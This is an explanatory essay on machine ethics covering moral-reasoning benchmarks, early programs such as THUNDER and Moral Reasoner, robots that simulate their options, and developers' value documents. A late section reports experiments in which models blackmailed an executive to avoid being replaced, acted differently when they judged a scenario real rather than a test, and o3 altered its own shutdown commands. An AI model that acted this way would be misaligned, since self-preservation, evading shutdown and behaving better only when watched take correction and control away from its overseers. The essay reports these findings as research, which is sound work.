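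Someone building a descriptive model can reply that the program was only meant to predict what people decide. By that standard, the program that frees the man is a poor model of the court, even though its answer is morally right. This is a good defence of Moral Reasoner, which Shultz presented as a model of ordinary reasoning. It would not help a company that used the same score to sell the program as a moral adviser, because the test did not measure whether its advice was good. *Computational Machine Ethics* lists normative and descriptive performance as separate things to evaluate.

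To describe people's moral judgements well, a model must also do more than match the majority. A good model of the people who considered the convoy dilemma should predict that 37 per cent would divert the food, and ideally which people. It should also reproduce people's mistakes. If people judge an act more harshly because of an irrelevant detail, a model that ignores the detail describes them less accurately but may judge better.

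Normative success is harder to measure because people disagree about the right answers. Researchers can check whether a reasonable person could defend a model's verdict, as they did in ten of the 69 evaluations, or whether the model treats similar cases alike, as they did in 28. They can also grade the model's reasons.

### Grading the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tries to grade a model's reasons. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, the model advises a person, such as someone deciding whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model itself must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Half of the dilemmas remain private.

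Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. In effect, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right. Suppose the criteria for the friend's meal were these, which are invented:

- It considers a kind way to be honest (+3).
- It recognises that the friend meant well (+2).
- It notes that praising the meal may lead to more of the same (+1).
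- It advises insulting the friend (−3).

The weights total 9, ignoring minus signs. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the insult gets 8 of the 9 points, or 89 per cent. The same answer with the insult gets 5, or 56 per cent. A blank page would get 3, or 33 per cent, because it contains no insult. It would score lower on the real benchmark, where fewer than one in ten criteria are negative.

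Chiu and colleagues used this method to grade the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, met between 72.0 and 85.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, and between 26.9 and 65.1 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores had almost no correlation with their results on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

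They also tested the benchmark by having six experts write poor, middling and good answers to 30 cases, and the scores separated the three levels. Five other experts wrote good answers that reached the opposite conclusions, and these scored about the same as the first group's good answers. This is evidence that the criteria reward reasoning rather than a particular verdict. TRUTH-TELLER's ethicists had no such check on their grading.

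Longer reasoning can score higher simply because it has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the model families, the smallest model scored highest, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may spell out more of their steps. They therefore also published a version of the score that corrects for length. Another language model graded the reasoning because people could not check so many criteria by hand, and its decisions did not always match the experts'.

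### A dispute over the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores had more to do with the test than with the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written free answers, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. They then measured how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list for the same case. These are some of the results from 100 cases:

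| Model | Score for its free answer | Share of the philosophers' criteria in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

In the comparison, the models could list most of the considerations the philosophers thought important. The small LLaMA models did this almost as well as the large ones, but their free answers were much worse. Listing considerations seems to be the easier part of judging. Someone deciding what to tell the friend about dinner also has to work out which consideration matters most.

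Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria combined several demands or required particular wording. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite such criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the changes. This changed 5,043 of 11,450 criteria, or 44 per cent, and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

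The size of the increase shows how much the scores depend on who writes the criteria, just as Moral Reasoner's verdicts depended on who entered the features. Two language models rewrote the criteria, and both were among the 13 whose scores rose. Under the new criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. The increase doesn't show whether the new criteria are fairer or so general that almost any sensible answer meets them. One way to check would be to see whether the experts' deliberately poor answers also score higher under the new criteria.

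Neither side compared the models' scores with those of people writing free answers to the full set of dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 per cent is below, near or above human performance.

### Telling the same story differently

A good judge should give the same verdict when only the wording of a story changes. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another language model to rewrite the Reddit disputes without changing the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. The researchers also changed the instructions, for instance by asking for an explanation before the verdict. They counted how often the verdict changed.

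| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, the same text again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to influence the judgment | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |

The top row is needed to interpret the others because the models' answers varied a little even when nothing changed. Trivial edits had no clear effect beyond that variation, but changing the point of view did. That effect could be partly justified, because a story told by a participant gives some evidence about that person's attitude. It is harder to see why giving the explanation first should change who was at fault.

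In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. People might also react badly to such confidence, but it is little evidence of whether he should have questioned her.

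These models were not the latest in 2026, and newer ones look steadier on simpler changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five newer model families each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded prompts, including a choice between moving a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no reliable change in how often they put the living creature first. Both results fit the table, where small changes of wording had little effect and changes of perspective had more.

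A model can be consistent and still judge badly, as a program that always prints "guilty" would. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own moral arguments, using rewards it assigned itself. Changing the order of the options reversed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. On another test, which presents a dispute from each person's side in turn, the model sided with both narrators 45.3 per cent of the time before training and still 44.0 per cent after.

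Four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt worked better than the training. They reduced reversals to 2.1 per cent and siding with both narrators to 26.8 per cent. Randomly chosen examples also reduced reversals, to 4.3 per cent, but the model then sided with both narrators slightly more often than before. A developer who measured only reversals would have thought that both sets of examples worked.

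### From good answers to moral competence

With its recklessness rule reversed, Moral Reasoner still classified the pig thief as blameworthy, but for the wrong reason. To describe this problem, researchers now distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons).

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for measuring competence in the journal *Nature*. They identify three challenges:

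- A model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which they call the facsimile problem.
- Moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations that interact.
- People who use the same model around the world have different moral views.

One recommendation is to combine adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. An adversarial test might use a version of the trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead. A model that has only learned the usual answer would still divert the trolley, killing one person without saving anyone. A confirmatory test might change one relevant fact at a time and check that the verdict changes when it should.

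*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's judgments have the structure that competence requires, instead of comparing them with a human baseline. This avoids treating one group's opinions as correct, but a slaveholder with coherent views might pass such a test, so it can establish only part of what a user would want to know. People also disagree about what "competence" means. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, if competence includes concern for others and responsibility for one's actions, current language models do not have it, however well they answer.

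### Traces and damage tests today

Reeves and Bain published traces of the steps their programs had taken. The closest modern equivalent is the reasoning that some language models write before they answer. It is much easier to read than THUNDER's data structures, but it may leave out what determined the answer. For many commercial models, researchers see only a model-generated summary of this reasoning. In the length-corrected version of *MoReBench*, models with better reasoning tended to give better final answers, but so few models were tested that the relationship could have been due to chance.

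Signs of careful thought in a trace can mislead too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 traces from three models and looked for places where the model checked or reconsidered its judgment. When a model did this under all three versions of the instructions, it reached the same verdict in all three only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never did so. This is probably because difficult disputes prompt more checking. A trace full of second thoughts is therefore a warning that the verdict could easily have been different.

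Shultz's other practice was to reverse one rule in the model at a time while keeping the cases the same. Equivalent tests are less common. Rewording tests change the cases instead of the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues came closer by altering the model itself, but their experiments did not study the steps in a judgment of blame.

To copy Shultz's test more closely, researchers would first find the activity in the model that seems to represent whether someone intended a harm. They would then suppress it and ask the model for verdicts on his cases of pig theft and negligent driving. If the model stopped blaming the thieves but still blamed the drivers, it would be using intention in much the way Moral Reasoner did. The researchers would also need to suppress an unrelated part of the activity for comparison, because the first suppression might simply have made the model worse at reading.

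## Making moral judgment govern the machine's own conduct

Most people who think it cruel to tie dynamite to a rabbit would also refuse to do it. THUNDER could not refuse anything, because it only read and printed text. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose book on causation supplied Shultz's court cases, described three abilities people need to be responsible for their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists them as understanding what the relevant norms require, reasoning about what to do in light of those norms, and controlling one's conduct accordingly. The early programs imitated parts of the first two abilities, but they had no conduct to control.

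### From a verdict to an action

Suppose someone installed THUNDER's rules in a household robot and told it to carry a pan of hot soup to the table while a toddler plays on the floor. The rules would not make the toddler any safer without several additions.

The robot has to come up with its own options, whereas THUNDER judged actions that characters in stories had already chosen. The robot must work out that it could walk straight past the child, go round, wait, or ask an adult for help. If going round is not on its list, the robot won't do it, however good its moral judgment is.

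The robot also has to predict the harms each option might cause, most of which will never occur. Moral Reasoner started from a harm that had already happened. THUNDER's rule E-2 counts a plan as bad if it damages something another person values, but every route past the child carries some risk of a spill, so the rule would have to take probability into account.

The moral verdict then has to change what the robot does. A designer could forbid every option that is wrong under the robot's rules, but this may leave it with nothing it is allowed to do. If the robot picks the least bad option instead, it will do something terrible whenever the alternatives look worse. Standing still does not avoid the problem, because a robot that stops in a doorway with boiling soup may be in a child's way.

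The robot must also decide in time to act. THUNDER took more than five minutes to process the rabbit story, but a toddler can cross a kitchen in seconds.

Finally, nobody describes the case for a robot. Guarini's network received phrases such as "in self-defence", but a robot's camera supplies only pixels. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* examines the step from a robot's perception to its ethical reasoning, using lethal force as the example. Briggs notes that Guarini's work concerned standalone judgment rather than control of a robot.

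### Where the name came from

The call for machines with their own ethics predates most of these designs. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) begins with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who started writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Like THUNDER's values, the laws have a fixed order of priority, but they apply to the robot's own behaviour.

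Writers on the subject usually credit Waldrop, an American science journalist, with the term "machine ethics". In the passage they quote, he argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that people might therefore need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He thought Carbonell's programs, which used a hierarchy of goals to guide their reasoning, gave a first glimpse of how a computer could make ethical choices. He suggested that someone might build a hierarchy that embodied ethical concepts, though he expected it to be hard to state exactly what those concepts should be.

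This is a documented link between POLITICS and machine ethics, but the purpose changed. Carbonell's goal trees only had to resemble somebody's goals, while Waldrop needed a tree of good goals, and POLITICS had no method for deciding which goals were good.

### Danielson's players and Gips's robot

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs whose principles governed their own moves. In his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), they played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Danielson was developing the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to accept moral constraints towards people who accept them too.

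Danielson's players could find out one another's principles before they moved. Four of the principles are enough to show what happened. Suppose each player meets one player of every kind, including its own, and scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

| Principle | Against a defector | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
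|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional: cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal: cooperate only if the other player would otherwise defect | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both players that cooperate conditionally beat the one that always defects, so accepting a constraint can benefit a player. But the reciprocal cooperator does best because it exploits the player that trusts everybody. Danielson defended reciprocal cooperation. Many people would say that a player who cheats the trusting has missed the point of morality. The table can't show whether they are right, because it only measures how well each player does for itself.

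The games also made the rest of the robot's task easy, because Danielson supplied both options and all the payoffs, and a player that can inspect its opponent's principle has little to predict.

The American computer scientist James Gips considered what a robot would need outside a game. His paper *Towards the Ethical Robot*, from 1991, rejected Asimov's laws as laws for slaves and went through the main ethical theories to see what each would require of a machine. To judge actions by their consequences, a robot would need ways to describe the present situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation that each would produce, and evaluate that situation. For the evaluation, Gips gave a weighted sum:

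goodness = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p* is how well a person fares and *w* is how much that person counts. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives other people none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut past the toddler spares the parent 1 point of trouble but has a 2 per cent chance of harming the child by 100 points. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 − 2, or −1, and the robot goes round the child. If the parent counts three times as much as the child, the total is 3 − 2, or +1, and the robot takes the shortcut.

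Gips's paper was a sketch, and he did not build the robot, but the paper shows how much of THUNDER a designer could have reused. THUNDER also ranked the people whose interests it considered, starting with itself and its family, but a ranking gives no way to weigh a small risk to one person against a certain benefit to another.

### A field forms

Little organised work on machine ethics existed until the 2000s, when the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach were among those who developed it. Wallach recalls co-chairing workshops in Baden, Germany, over three summers, when the topic was still minor. In 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI research, sponsored its first symposium on machine ethics, in Virginia. By Wallach's account, most of the talks were philosophical or legal, and only three involved working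 programs, which he called "pretty primitive".

Those programs mostly gave advice; Wallach's examples were MedEthEx and McLaren's two programs. *The status of machine ethics* (2007), the Andersons' report on the symposium they had organised, instead described the ultimate goal as creating an ethical machine. In a paper that starts from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", Susan Leigh Anderson set an autonomous machine as the goal but recommended building an ethical adviser first. An adviser would make ethics computable without anyone having to decide the machine's own moral status.

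The philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters them. *Computational Machine Ethics* summarises his four kinds:

- An ethical-impact agent affects people for good or ill but has no ethical mechanism. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved children in camel races in Qatar.
- An implicit ethical agent avoids wrongdoing because of how someone built it. A cash machine pays out honestly but contains no representation of honesty.
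- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them, as a chess program represents the board and works out its legal moves.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments and has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do.

THUNDER represented values and reasoned with them, as an explicit ethical agent does, but it was not an agent. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) argued that robots could act from ethical principles, at least in limited situations. Acting from a principle requires more than acting in accordance with it. The cash machine, for example, acts in accordance with honesty but would cheat if somebody changed its program.

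The Andersons moved from advice to action in their work on care for the elderly. In the introduction to their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, they discuss a care robot that promises to remind a woman when her favourite programme is on, and they doubt that it could decide correctly if keeping this promise conflicted with a more important duty. Their own 2008 system, EthEl, used the three duties from MedEthEx to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to a supervisor. If the patient refuses a painkiller, little harm follows at first, so the robot can respect the decision. As the hours pass, the expected harm may grow until the same principle requires a report. EthEl added time to MedEthEx's scores and acted directly on the result.

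In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, the Andersons argued that explicit principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists should guide autonomous machines, and that ethicists would probably agree in many of the areas where people use these machines. Their Machine Ethics website divides the work into finding agreed cases, identifying the duties involved, deriving a principle that balances those duties, and installing the principle in a system that can then choose actions and justify its choices. GenEth also covered the first three steps, which model ethicists' judgment, while the fourth uses that model to constrain a machine's conduct.

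Researchers have built these programs faster than they have tested them. *Computational Machine Ethics* found no evaluation in nearly half of the top-down papers it covered, those whose programs applied stated principles instead of learning from examples.

### Who cites the early programs

Of the early programs, only the last two, TRUTH-TELLER and SIROCCO, are regularly cited in the machine ethics literature. The 2008 paper on MoralDM and McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* both cite these two but none of the earlier programs. Both are McLaren's own programs, so the citations in his chapter are not evidence of influence. *Computational Machine Ethics*, from 2025, is better evidence. It cites four papers by McLaren, two of them with Ashley, and nothing on POLITICS, THUNDER, JUDGE or Moral Reasoner.

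The field's founders also knew of McLaren's programs. Wallach's talk is one example, and another is the Andersons' 2007 article in *AI Magazine*, which discussed TRUTH-TELLER alongside Guarini's network, according to an outline on the website CogSci Summaries. ProEthica's builders later went further and adopted part of McLaren's method.

The gaps have several possible explanations. *Computational Machine Ethics* leaves out research that analyses how people make ethical decisions, which would exclude POLITICS, JUDGE and Moral Reasoner. It also describes the field as about two decades old and claims only to be representative. Danielson, Gips, Waldrop and MoralDM are missing from its references, so the omissions are not limited to models of human judgment. Awad and colleagues found in 2022 that cognitive science was less represented than other disciplines in work on ethical machines. Bain, Reeves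 and Shultz had all presented their programs to the Cognitive Science Society, so researchers from other fields may not have come across them.

Reference lists can miss influences, because writers choose what to acknowledge and ideas can also spread through textbooks. The 2025 survey, for example, cites Janet Kolodner's 1993 textbook on case-based reasoning, the method that JUDGE used. But a shared general method is weak evidence of influence, and someone could think of ranking values without having read Reeves. Asimov had ranked rules for robots more than forty years before THUNDER. If a later system uses ranked values, remembered cases or rules about intention but doesn't cite the early programs, we can say only that it resembles them.

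### A robot that simulates its options

In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, working in Bristol, built a small robot that chose its actions by predicting their results. It moved around an area with a "hole" in the floor. Other robots stood in for people and walked towards the hole without noticing it. The robot carried a simulation of itself, the hole and the others, and worked through a cycle about twice a second:

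1. It lists its possible next movements, including standing still.
2. It simulates each one for several seconds ahead, assuming that the others keep moving as they are.
3. It scores the outcome for itself and for the human. Safety scores 0, falling into the hole scores 10, and a collision scores 4.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes the option that is safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the option that is least dangerous for the human.
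5. It starts the movement, then begins again with fresh information.

Winfield and colleagues illustrated the scoring with four options.

| Option | Score for the robot | Score for the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

Without the rule, the robot would go left or stand still. The rule makes it go right and bump into the human, which is worse for the robot but keeps the human out of the hole. This worked in the experiment with one stand-in for the human, where the robot left its own route and blocked the stand-in's path.

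When two stand-ins were heading for the hole, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials. It did not store its choice of which one to save, so each new cycle could send it back towards the other, and it lost too much time changing direction. A designer could make it stick to a choice, but then it might keep chasing one that had already stopped while the other fell in.

The fourth step reproduces two of Asimov's laws, putting human safety above the robot's own. *Computational Machine Ethics* lists a later version of the design, by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield, under those laws. The robot had far less moral knowledge than THUNDER. It could not distinguish a person falling into a hole from one climbing in to fix a pipe, and would block both. But it had every component that THUNDER lacked, and people could have observed it acting correctly.

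### Proofs, penalties and deadlines

A designer who wants richer moral rules can have the robot reason about them before it acts. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. The proof uses a deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. People choose the logic and the ethical code it expresses.

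Under the proposal, a robot may act only if it can prove that its ethical code permits the action. This avoids trouble in most settings, but the robot may fail to find a proof only because the code doesn't cover the case or the search was too short. In an expressive logic, no procedure can always determine whether a proof exists. The robot with the soup would need a proof before walking and also before standing still, and if it found neither, the rule would permit neither option.

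Dan Hendrycks and colleagues attached a learned judge to an acting program in 2021. Their agents played text adventure games, choosing at each step the action with the highest expected reward. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained to recognise wrongdoing, and subtracted a penalty whenever it classed an action as immoral:

adjusted value = expected reward − penalty, if the judge classes the action as wrong

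Suppose stealing a lamp is worth 5 points, buying one is worth 3, and the penalty for an immoral act is 10. Stealing falls to −5, so the agent buys the lamp. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the penalty reduced immoral behaviour without making the agents worse at the games. Unlike the simulated robot, the agent needed no separate rule for every kind of wrong. But a fixed penalty treats all wrongs alike. If the only choices are a lie worth 1 point and a murder worth 5, their scores fall to −9 and −5, so the agent commits the murder. The designer could scale the penalty to how serious the wrong is, but would need a formula for seriousness, which Reeves never gave.

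Machines also need a way to decide by a deadline. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* applies LIDA, a general model of how minds select actions, to ethical problems. LIDA borrows from the psychologist William James the idea that deliberation consists of proposals and objections. One process proposes an action and a timer starts. If no objection arrives before the time runs out, the agent acts. An objection stops the timer and allows other proposals. The agent can therefore decide quickly, but even a good objection has no effect on the action if it arrives too late.

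### Value documents for language models

Companies that develop language models now write documents describing how the models should behave. The documents cover the models' actions as well as their words, because many models can send email, run programs and spend money for a user. Developers apply the documents mostly through training.

Besides the ranking of priorities, the document Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints, which other considerations can't outweigh. For example, Claude should never give serious help to someone trying to make biological weapons capable of mass casualties. The constraints restrict Claude's own actions and do not direct it to prevent such things in the world, so, as Anthropic points out, Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing.

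Anthropic's constraints on Claude avoid the problem of the robot with the soup, which may have no permitted option. They allow the model to refuse, even if a harm then happens. Asimov's first law requires the opposite, because it forbids allowing harm through inaction, and so does the rule in Winfield's robot. Anthropic adds that refusal can still conflict with Claude's other values, so the constraints do not make refusal a safe answer to ordinary requests.

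Anthropic also ranks safety above ethics. By safety it means chiefly that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. Training may have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. If so, acting on its own moral judgment against its overseers would do the most damage when that judgment was worst. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie or sabotage the work to get its way.

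OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. Its main device is a chain of command that puts rules nobody may override first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from the developer who builds a product on the model, and from the user, with default guidelines last. Unlike THUNDER, which settled conflicts according to which value mattered more, the chain of command settles them mostly according to who gave the instruction.

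In September 2025 OpenAI added rules for longer tasks. The model and the user should agree on a scope that covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and ask. The scope also needs a time or condition after which the model must stop unless the user renews the scope. These are nearly the same additions the household robot needed, written as instructions in English. Whether they work depends on how reliably training has taught the model to follow them.

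### When conduct departs from judgment

A model can call an action wrong in one conversation and perform it in another. Researchers can measure this by asking the model to judge a set of actions, then placing it in situations where it could take them. In a hypothetical test, a model might judge 90 of 100 actions wrong and later carry out 9 of those 90. It would have acted against its stated judgment in 10 per cent of those cases, which a test of verdicts alone would not detect.

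In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that came close to this design. They gave 16 models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the message anyway. Better detection of moral features would not have helped in these cases, because the models had already identified the moral problem.

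The researchers then added explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage. In the version they tested, this reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Instructions that clear would have determined what any of the early rule-based programs did, but they are one of many influences on a language model's output.

The scenario was contrived. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 whether it thought it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. This might mean that the model behaves better when it suspects someone is watching, or only that the runs it found convincing differed in other ways.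 Either way, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

Training can also change a model's conduct in ways nobody intended. In tests reported in May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 altered the commands that would have shut it down. The researchers suspected that its training had rewarded getting round obstacles more than following instructions. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but they do show that a model's verdicts and its actions need separate tests.

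### Whether machines should be moral agents at all

Some critics think the whole aim is a mistake. *Just Another Artifact* attributes misplaced hopes and fears about AI to people's inappropriate identification with machines. In 2019 the ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents and found none convincing. They argued that much of what the field calls ethics is ordinary safety. For example, an engineer can use a sensor to make a lawnmower stop when a child runs in front of it. Calling the lawnmower moral only adds the risk that people will trust it too much.

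By this argument, Winfield's robot has a good safety system but no ethics. The objection is stronger when it concerns blame. If a care robot decides not to report a patient who has stopped taking her medicine, and she dies, its manufacturer would have a strong incentive to attribute the death to the robot's moral judgment. The people who chose its principles and thresholds and put it in the home would then be harder to hold responsible.

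Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) accept part of this. They think it is clearly better to build implicitly ethical machines, because people can evaluate the moral choices during development and give assurances about what the machine will do. But where a machine's surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for that, they see explicit moral reasoning as the only option. A lawnmower's designer can list the dangers in advance, but the developer of a language model that answers strangers' emails cannot list every message that might arrive.

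Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that nobody has to put a machine in that position. A company could let the email system draft messages but require a person to send them, which would have stopped the blackmail regardless of the model's reasoning. That requirement would also remove much of the reason for using the system, and a person who approves hundreds of drafts a day will not read each one carefully. If companies will let machines act unsupervised in open-ended settings anyway, Dennis and Slavkovik's case for explicit moral reasoning is strong. But their case gives companies no reason to hand over the decision in the first place, and it does not shift responsibility for the outcome from the company to the machine.
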